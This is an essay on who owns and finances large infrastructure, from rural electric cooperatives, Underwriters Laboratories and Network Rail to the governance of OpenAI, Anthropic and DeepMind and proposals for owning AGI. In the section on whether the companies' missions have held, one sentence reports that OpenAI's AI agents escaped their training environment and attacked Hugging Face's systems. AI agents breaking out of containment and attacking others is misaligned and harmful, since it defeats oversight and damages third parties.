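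In 1944 Congress fixed the interest rate on federal loans to rural electric cooperatives at 2 per cent, close to the government's own borrowing rate at the time. The rate stayed there until 1973 while market rates rose, so the subsidy grew after most farms had electricity. In 1969 the cooperatives founded their own lender, which raised money from private investors and had made more than $4 billion of long-term loans by the end of 1987. By then the cooperatives could show banks their customers, equipment and decades of repayments.

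Power stations were a much riskier investment than power lines. Wabash Valley Power, an Indiana cooperative, owned 17 per cent of the Marble Hill nuclear plant and went bankrupt in 1985 after the plant's main owner abandoned it. Cajun Electric, a Louisiana cooperative that owned 30 per cent of the River Bend reactor, went bankrupt in 1994. It owed the federal government about $4 billion, of which the government recovered only part.

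Electric cooperatives now serve 42 million people, according to the *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet* from NRECA, their trade association. Smith (2026) argues in the *North Carolina Law Review* that many of their boards no longer answer to members. According to Smith, directors encourage proxy voting, in which a member hands their vote to somebody else, and obstruct challengers. If that is right, it weakens the case for exempting cooperatives from regulation, since members who can't remove the board or switch supplier have little other protection.

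### Farmers' telephone lines

Rural telephone cooperatives had members but no lender, and many struggled. After Bell's patents expired, farmers built thousands of small mutual systems, sometimes using fence wire for lines and glass jars as insulators. The Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Telephone Service* (1974) counts about 60,000 mutuals and other telephone organisations at their peak in 1927. Many kept poor accounts and did almost no maintenance, and fewer farmers had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920. New electric lines also worsened service by causing a hum on the farmers' single-wire circuits.

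In 1949 Congress let the Rural Electrification Administration lend for rural telephone service at 2 per cent for up to 35 years. The agency would finance only dial equipment, which most mutuals (small telephone companies owned by their subscribers) were too small to afford. By June 1950, 43 mutuals in Iowa had combined into one cooperative so that they could apply. Congress had given existing telephone companies priority for the loans, and many commercial firms borrowed too, so the later spread of rural telephones is better evidence for the value of long-term credit than for the value of cooperative ownership.

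### The Rockefeller Foundation and the cyclotron

Charitable foundations financed work that was too uncertain for lenders. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the cyclotron, a machine that uses a magnet to steer particles round a widening spiral until they move fast enough to break up atoms. In the 1930s he built a series of larger cyclotrons with money from foundations, the university and a few private donors. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised $1.15 million towards a cyclotron with magnet poles 184 inches across, although nobody knew what it would discover and the foundation did not expect its money back.

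Two years later Lawrence was using that magnet to test ways of separating uranium-235 for the bomb project. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge that resulted from this work cost around $480 million, more than 400 times the foundation's grant. The army helped pay to finish the cyclotron after the war, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the larger accelerators that followed. Foundations could support the science for about a decade, until the next useful experiment cost more than they could give.

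### Testing and standards

Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when insurers were paying for fires caused by electric wiring. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, persuaded insurers to fund a small laboratory to test wires, switches and other equipment. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, which gave the laboratory a reason to please them. But insurers wanted honest results, and manufacturers gained little from a safety mark that nobody trusted. The laboratory needed test benches and engineers, which cost a tiny fraction of what power stations did.

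Safety testing does not seem to require non-profit status. Since the late 1980s the federal workplace-safety agency has recognised other laboratories, some of them for-profit, to test equipment to the same standards. Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing business into a company, UL Solutions. In April 2024 the non-profit parent of UL Solutions sold shares in it to the public for about $950 million but kept most of the votes.

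Non-profit status does not stop companies from using a standards body against their rivals. In the early 1970s, an executive of the leading maker of a safety device for boilers also helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an inquiry to the society about a competitor's design, and the society's reply suggested that the design was unsafe. His company's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under the antitrust laws, although it had made no profit from the affair.

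The internet's technical rules come from similar bodies. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force, most of whom work for companies or universities, agree on protocols that anyone may use without charge. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates domain names and gets most of its income from fees charged to the businesses that sell them. Its contract with the United States government ended in 2016. Neither body had to finance the cables and data centres that its rules govern.

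In November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the Task Force, agreed to sell the registry for addresses ending in .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry was itself a non-profit with about ten million names, many belonging to charities. The Internet Society wanted an endowment to replace its yearly income from the registry. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years, which would have let the price more than double.

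The registry's contract gave ICANN the right to refuse a change of control. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, urged ICANN to use that right, and on 30 April 2020 ICANN blocked the conversion, which the non-profit in charge had wanted. ICANN objected that the registry would have to serve investors and carry $360 million of new debt. Glaeser and Shleifer had described this danger of a non-profit converting after customers had come to rely on the promise.

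### Network Rail and the missing shareholders

Britain transferred its railway tracks to a non-profit after Railtrack, a listed company, had failed. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail shattered under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack had known about the cracks for months, and new rails were lying beside the line. It relied on contractors for maintenance and had no full record of its track's condition. Since it could not tell which other rails might break, it imposed more than 1,200 emergency speed limits across the network.

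Hart and colleagues' model predicts that a private owner will cut costs in ways that damage quality. But the model assumes that the owner knows how each saving affects quality, and Railtrack often did not. It lost £534 million before tax in the year to March 2001, while the estimated cost of its upgrade of the main line to north-west England was rising. In October 2001 the government refused to give it more money, and the High Court put it into administration, a form of bankruptcy that kept the trains running.

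Network Rail bought Railtrack in October 2002 for £500 million. It was a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Each member promised to pay a token £1 if the company failed and received no dividend, so members did not lose money when the company spent wastefully. Network Rail began with just over 100 members. Some came from train operators and other railway businesses, a larger group came from the general public, and the state was also a member. Members could vote on directors, but a panel that the board appointed chose the public members, so the directors influenced who supervised them.

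Punctuality recovered, from 78 per cent of trains in 2001–02 to over 90 per cent by the end of the decade. Some maintenance failures continued. In 2007 faulty points derailed a train at Grayrigg in Cumbria and killed a passenger. In a 2011 review for the government, Roy McNulty put the efficiency gap between Britain's railways and four European systems at about 40 per cent, though he blamed the fragmented industry as well as Network Rail.

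Network Rail had no share capital to absorb losses, so it could borrow cheaply only because the government guaranteed its debt. Its net debt rose from about £10 billion in 2003 to more than £30 billion by 2013. Lenders had no reason to worry about how well the company spent the money, since taxpayers would repay them either way. Official statisticians counted the company as private for years, which kept this borrowing out of the national debt.

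New European accounting rules ended that arrangement. In December 2013 the Office for National Statistics announced that Network Rail would count as part of central government from September 2014. The company stopped selling bonds and borrowed from the government instead, under a fixed limit, and in 2015 the transport secretary became its only member. The estimated cost of electrifying the Great Western main line rose from £874 million in 2013 to £2.8 billion in 2015. Under the limit, Network Rail could no longer cover such an increase by borrowing more, and ministers delayed or cancelled other electrification projects.

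### Who would lend to an organisation without owners?

Non-profits suited testing, standard-setting and early research because the work needed little capital and its value depended on people trusting the results. Cooperatives suited rural electricity because its customers were unattractive to companies but could repay long-term loans, which the federal government agreed to provide. Cooperatives and non-profits seldom took on national networks or large power stations alone, and when they joined such projects, taxpayers usually backed the debt.

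Britain's Central Electricity Board built the national grid without shareholders or a government guarantee. By law, it controlled the bulk supply of electricity and could recover its costs from the suppliers who bought it. This made its revenue safe enough for lenders to do without either form of backing. An organisation developing an unproven technology for uncertain demand cannot offer lenders comparable security.

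## How are leading AI developers organised, and have their public missions held?

OpenAI began as an organisation of that kind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded it as a non-profit in San Francisco in December 2015, to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave about $130 million, according to OpenAI. Training large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for them.

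Like OpenAI, its rivals DeepMind and Anthropic wanted investors' money without giving investors the final say. DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation.

### A cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and later investors less. Anything beyond the cap went to the non-profit. One of the first investors who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. The non-profit would get $2 billion if that stake earned $3 billion, but nothing if it earned $600 million.

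The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and committed about $13 billion in all. In Hansmann's terms, OpenAI had split ownership between the non-profit, which had control, and investors, who had most of the earnings that anyone could reasonably expect.

### Five days in November 2023

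On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No investor had a seat on the board or a right to overrule it. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

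OpenAI's directors had residual control over the company, but its most valuable assets were its employees, who could resign and join a competitor. Railway owners do not face this risk because their main assets are physical. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

This was a poor test of whether a mission can withstand pressure for profit, though. The board barely explained itself to the staff, and a law firm's review for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety. The episode does show that formal control gives little real power when the staff side with the other party.

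### What the foundation owns and controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped the proposal the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, who both supervise charities. On 28 October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

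Whether that exchange was good for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps totalled $1 trillion across all investors (the real total is not public), leaving aside the foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total paid out to owners | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
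| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI is merely very profitable, but loses heavily if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income, which is what the cap was meant to address.

The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the attorneys general added conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and the foundation had a year to find a second director who was not on that board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement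 on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents these as concessions that ensure OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose.

The foundation met the deadline about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the restructuring, nine of the foundation's other ten directors also sit on the company's board. If the foundation voted on whether to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the voters would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The critics also object to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when Altman and two other OpenAI leaders owned shares in Cerebras.

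On 1 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the foundation had become the largest American charity by assets. According to tax filing details quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Both have almost certainly gained value since.

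The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, adds that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over the past eight months. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as private. Distributing 5 per cent would mean giving away more than $8 billion a year, and the foundation would have to sell shares to raise that much.

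### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders tried to secure its mission without a charity. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

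A charter can't make directors strike that balance well, so Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors but have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether this power was secure, because shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published.

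*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, though one was empty. It also reports finding nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Any such power would have to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, and the first trades at $111.50 briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported. What the buyers got was one of five classes of share:

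| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
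| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' voting majority does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, and would still keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. In the 1920s, the promoters of electricity holding companies needed layers of companies to separate control from ownership as completely.

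The Trust and the founders together choose every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and can only give advice and change the board. A board majority chosen by the trustees could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the founders' share carries no vote on the seats the trustees fill. But Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter, so the founders can block either.

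Besides blocking decisions, Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches this conclusion from a close reading of the prospectus. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could use their votes if they agreed with the founders.

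Outside investors have much less power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. If that rule still applies after the flotation and votes are counted in the usual way, nobody can now reach a supermajority without the founders.

The balance will shift as founders leave. If a majority of them can't agree on a vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, and it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days. The Trust's share never expires, so after that lapse control of the board would rest with trustees who choose their own successors, as the boards of many non-profits do. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth place is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they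 make a good body for governance but not for AI safety.

### DeepMind asks Google for independence

When Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, the founders obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their work. When Google put itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, the founders began negotiating to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, the form without shareholders that Network Rail had. Under their proposal, Alphabet would keep paying for the research and receive an exclusive licence to use it.

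DeepMind's talks with Alphabet went on for years. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told staff in April that the talks had failed. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since it lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Under DeepMind's plan, Alphabet would have backed the laboratory financially, as the government backed Network Rail's debts, but would not have controlled it.

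In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half of the shareholders' votes, so outside investors have no more power there than at Anthropic, but no trust or charity appoints any of its directors.

### Have the missions cost anything?

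The companies describe their aims in similar terms but are organised differently, and OpenAI has changed its form twice, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether form affects what they do. Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, makes this comparison in her report *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concludes that it does not. She argues that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. She attributes this to the cost of the technology, which keeps companies dependent on new money whatever their charters require.

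The figures support her claim about the pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Lévesque cites revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so the commitments equal about 18 years of revenue at that rate. A company in that position has to grow very fast or find more investors.

OpenAI's cap on profits is the clearest case of a developer dropping a safeguard to raise capital. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could sharply cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI removed the cap that October. It also removed the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filings, along with a phrase about not needing to make a financial return. The wording probably matters less than the attorneys general's safety condition,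 which binds the directors.

Other evidence against OpenAI is harder to interpret. *OpenAI Report Card* criticises the company for closing four safety teams, but two closed in 2024, before the agreement with the attorneys general. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was training them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. The accident suggests poor precautions, but it does not show whether anyone put profit ahead of them.

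Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, and dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It had decided that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on.

Yet Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that the companies never accept a cost. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with other government contractors. In 2022 DeepMind, which had failed to get a special charter from Alphabet, published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, free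 for anyone to use. This was a large contribution to biology, though Alphabet could easily afford it.

The most recent case came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also suspended general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own research.

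A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless competitors also slowed down, so Anthropic did more alone than he had expected. But in December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors had not promised to wait.

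The delay is also better evidence about the founders than about the company's structure. Amodei runs Anthropic, and he and his co-founders control the general shareholder vote, so he did not need the Trust to make him wait. The Trust is meant to protect the mission from a chief executive or investors who want to abandon it, and no publicly known dispute has yet tested whether it can.

The three companies may also resemble one another because they compete for the same customers and researchers. A company that waits six months may lose both to one that does not. If competition explains the resemblance, Lévesque's comparison shows only that legal form has made little difference among close rivals that all need money, not that it is unimportant in general.

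### Who can take a public benefit to court?

A public benefit charter mostly protects directors who want to put the mission first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to own a forum for public debate. But he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public and refused.

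The charter does far less to restrain directors who want to put profit first. Under Delaware law, they satisfy their duty to balance the interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some sensible people would approve it. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they largely choose how to measure it. The few public benefit corporations that were already listed, such as the spectacles maker Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little comparable experience.

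Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's opening price, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but a fund that sues is more likely to want higher profits than slower research. Customers, workers who lose their jobs to AI and people harmed by a model have no claim under the charter, although they may have one under other laws. Shareholders and directors can vote to drop the public benefit status, by a simple majority unless the charter requires more.

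Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce its mission on behalf of people who own no shares. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no equivalent enforcer. But the attorneys general can also renegotiate the terms they agreed with OpenAI. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if it asked them to change those terms because its structure was deterring buyers.

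## What do proposals for owning advanced AI take from these histories?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, proposes that shareholder companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people are paid for. The industry moved closer to this plan when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Other writers want a single government or a consortium of governments to own AGI.

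### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In Bostrom's model, people and governments anywhere may buy shares in the company or companies that develop AGI, with a cap of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The host government sets safety rules and can stop a company from releasing a product. It also promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government might exempt it from the antitrust laws and restrict its rivals' access to chips. That would be more government protection than Theodore Vail obtained for AT&T.

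He prefers companies to a new international body because courts and investors already know how property law works. Wide ownership should also give more people a reason to oppose the company's seizure, including politicians and foreign funds with money in it. Multinationals in unstable countries take on prominent local families as partners for similar protection. For extra protection, the company could spread its data centres across several countries, or build them to shut down unless enough of those countries keep sending a coded signal.

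The histories of railways and telephones support only part of this. Governments often took over private networks, but they usually compensated the owners. Switzerland offered somewhat less than the market price for its railways, and the United States maintained AT&T's dividend when it took control of the telephones in 1918. Property law protected investors' money fairly well but their control much less. A government could therefore respect shareholders' property by buying out an AGI company at a fair price and still end up as the sole owner of AGI.

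### Would shareholders be more equal than citizens?

Bostrom argues that his share-ownership model is fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. World wealth has a Gini of about 0.89. He puts share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and a project that all Americans owned equally at 0.96.

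The 0.96 is simple to check. If a fraction s of the world's people own something, and the Gini among those owners is g, then the Gini for the whole world is

G = 1 − s(1 − g).

Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, and equal stakes mean that g is 0, so G is 0.958.

The figure for shares is a guess. Standard databases don't measure it, so Bostrom starts from the Gini for wealth and adds a little, because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth. The same formula shows how sensitive the answer is, using invented values:

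| People who own shares | Gini among the owners | Gini for the world |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Bostrom notes that the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the shares Americans hold in listed companies, so shareholdings are probably very unequal among owners. A small change could reverse his ranking.

The comparison also assumes that an American project would give foreigners nothing. If it divided a tenth of the benefits equally among people in the rest of the world, its Gini coefficient would fall to about 0.86, lower than Bostrom's figure for shares. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for his own model, noting that governments would tax the companies and their shareholders and spend the money on people who own no shares.

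Bostrom wants to spread influence as well as money. He suggests share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company had 900 million one-vote shares, 99 million ten-vote shares and 1 million thousand-vote shares, holders of the thousand-vote shares would own 0.1 per cent of the company and cast 35 per cent of the votes. At Anthropic, seven founders have a majority of the votes on most questions, regardless of how many foreigners buy the stock.

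The point about geography still holds. A purely national project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity, while corporate ownership includes some of those people as shareholders.

Critics also object that China limits foreign investment and tightly controls its companies, and that even the United States may be unable to promise credibly that it will never seize an AGI developer. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely his model is, not whether it would be good, and that investors' demand for American bonds shows they still trust the country to keep its financial commitments. Another complaint is that share ownership does nothing about misuse or AI that escapes human control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules to the model, though he accepts that people who want to pause AI need a different proposal.

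Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would enrich the laboratory leaders and early investors who have put everyone in danger. Bostrom doesn't think society should punish people retrospectively for following the incentives it gave them. He would rely on moral criticism instead, and says that higher taxes are compatible with his model if they stay well below 100 per cent. This answer is weak if the incentives are the problem, because the promise of secure profits would strengthen them.

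### How Intelsat came about

Governments have shared ownership of a new, strategically important and profitable technology once before. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe the case in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

In the summer of 1960 AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned a global satellite system. The company already carried almost all international calls from the United States, and its own satellite research was well advanced. Its design used medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the system needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. This design suited the busy routes between America and Europe, but not the aims of officials who wanted American satellites to serve poor countries before those countries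 turned to the Soviet Union.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. The answers included a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite network. His officials disagreed about who should own the network. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it feared that passing a law would take too long. The State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership, State so that it could do the negotiating and Justice because it disliked monopolies.

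The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created Comsat, a shareholder company with an official mandate to build the satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers could buy half the shares, and the public bought the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the US president appointed three more directors. AT&T could take part but could not run the system alone. Comsat raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell.

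The United States kept the first negotiations small. It left out the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote per country. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, realised they didn't have the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead. The United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to offset the European bloc.

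In August 1964 these countries agreed to form Intelsat, which would own the satellites while Comsat managed them. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got a share of the profits, free access to the technical data and the right to own their ground stations. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico helped give the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

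Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days on a budget, a contract or a launch, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could supply. Europe could therefore delay the United States but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

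Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It used geostationary satellites, which orbit at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stay above one spot. These needed simpler and cheaper ground stations, as the State Department and the military had hoped.

The allies had accepted American control in 1964 because the agreement was temporary. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from Comsat over the next six years, and let members set up regional systems. Each country had one vote in a separate assembly.

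Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade. The Soviet Union's Intersputnik, set up in 1971, stayed small. Competition came from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Rivals forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules required uniform prices, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. The United States also had less use for Intelsat after the Cold War. Its members privatised it in 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

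### Could governments do the same for AGI?

MacAskill and Hadshar draw several lessons from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. A consortium can build something commercially valuable, and can do it fast if a few allies sign a temporary deal and negotiate the permanent one later. Weighted votes can leave the leading country in charge while giving its partners some influence. The founders can also steer the technology, as Intelsat's did when they chose geostationary satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar claim that Intelsat is a better model for an international AGI project than people have noticed, but they don't claim that such a project would be a good idea.

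They concede some large differences. AGI would matter far more to armies, so the United States would be less willing to share it. Governments had developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas companies lead in AI and own nearly all the chips. The United States also depends more on its allies this time, because TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs. That gives the allies a reason to hold out for better terms. In 1964 the allies had little to bargain with, so the talks were short.

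When Intelsat began, the United States was also the only Western country that could launch the kind of satellites Intelsat used, so an ally that left had no alternative.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the idea as a draft treaty. Nine founding members, including the United States, would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the training of the most advanced models anywhere else. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stopped training such models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

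Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition would prevent the United States from making major decisions alone if companies bought the whole 23 per cent. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so the United States would then have 52 of the 77 percentage points that did, which is just over two-thirds.

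The note favours such a project only tentatively. The project might prevent any one country from dominating the rest and leave more time for safety work, but it could also be slow, badly run and too powerful. Bostrom adds that employing staff from many countries would make secrets hard to keep, and that the project would achieve little unless governments also stopped its competitors.

### A national project or a public alternative?

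The case for a national project rests mostly on security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that the American government would end up directing the work through an arrangement like its contracts with arms manufacturers. Advocates of outright nationalisation add that companies racing one another can't be careful without falling behind. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, but its secrecy also kept most members of Congress from knowing what they were funding. An AGI project would carry a further danger, because a government that could automate its police and army would need the cooperation of fewer people.

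Supporters of "public AI" propose, more modestly, that public bodies build and run some AI systems alongside the companies. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that a government without its own AI capacity will depend on a handful of contractors. Switzerland tried a version of public AI in 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and inspect.

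Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has long opposed government control of advanced computing, arguing that it would concentrate power, slow invention and fail to bind rival countries. Advocates of public AI answer that a public option adds a competitor and takes nothing away from anyone. This is Roosevelt's yardstick argument for the Tennessee Valley Authority. The private utilities' reply, that a subsidised service is a poor measure of what an unsubsidised one should charge, still applies. Thierer's objection is much stronger against a state monopoly than against a project like Apertus, which is far smaller than the leading companies' efforts.

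### Should the government hold shares?

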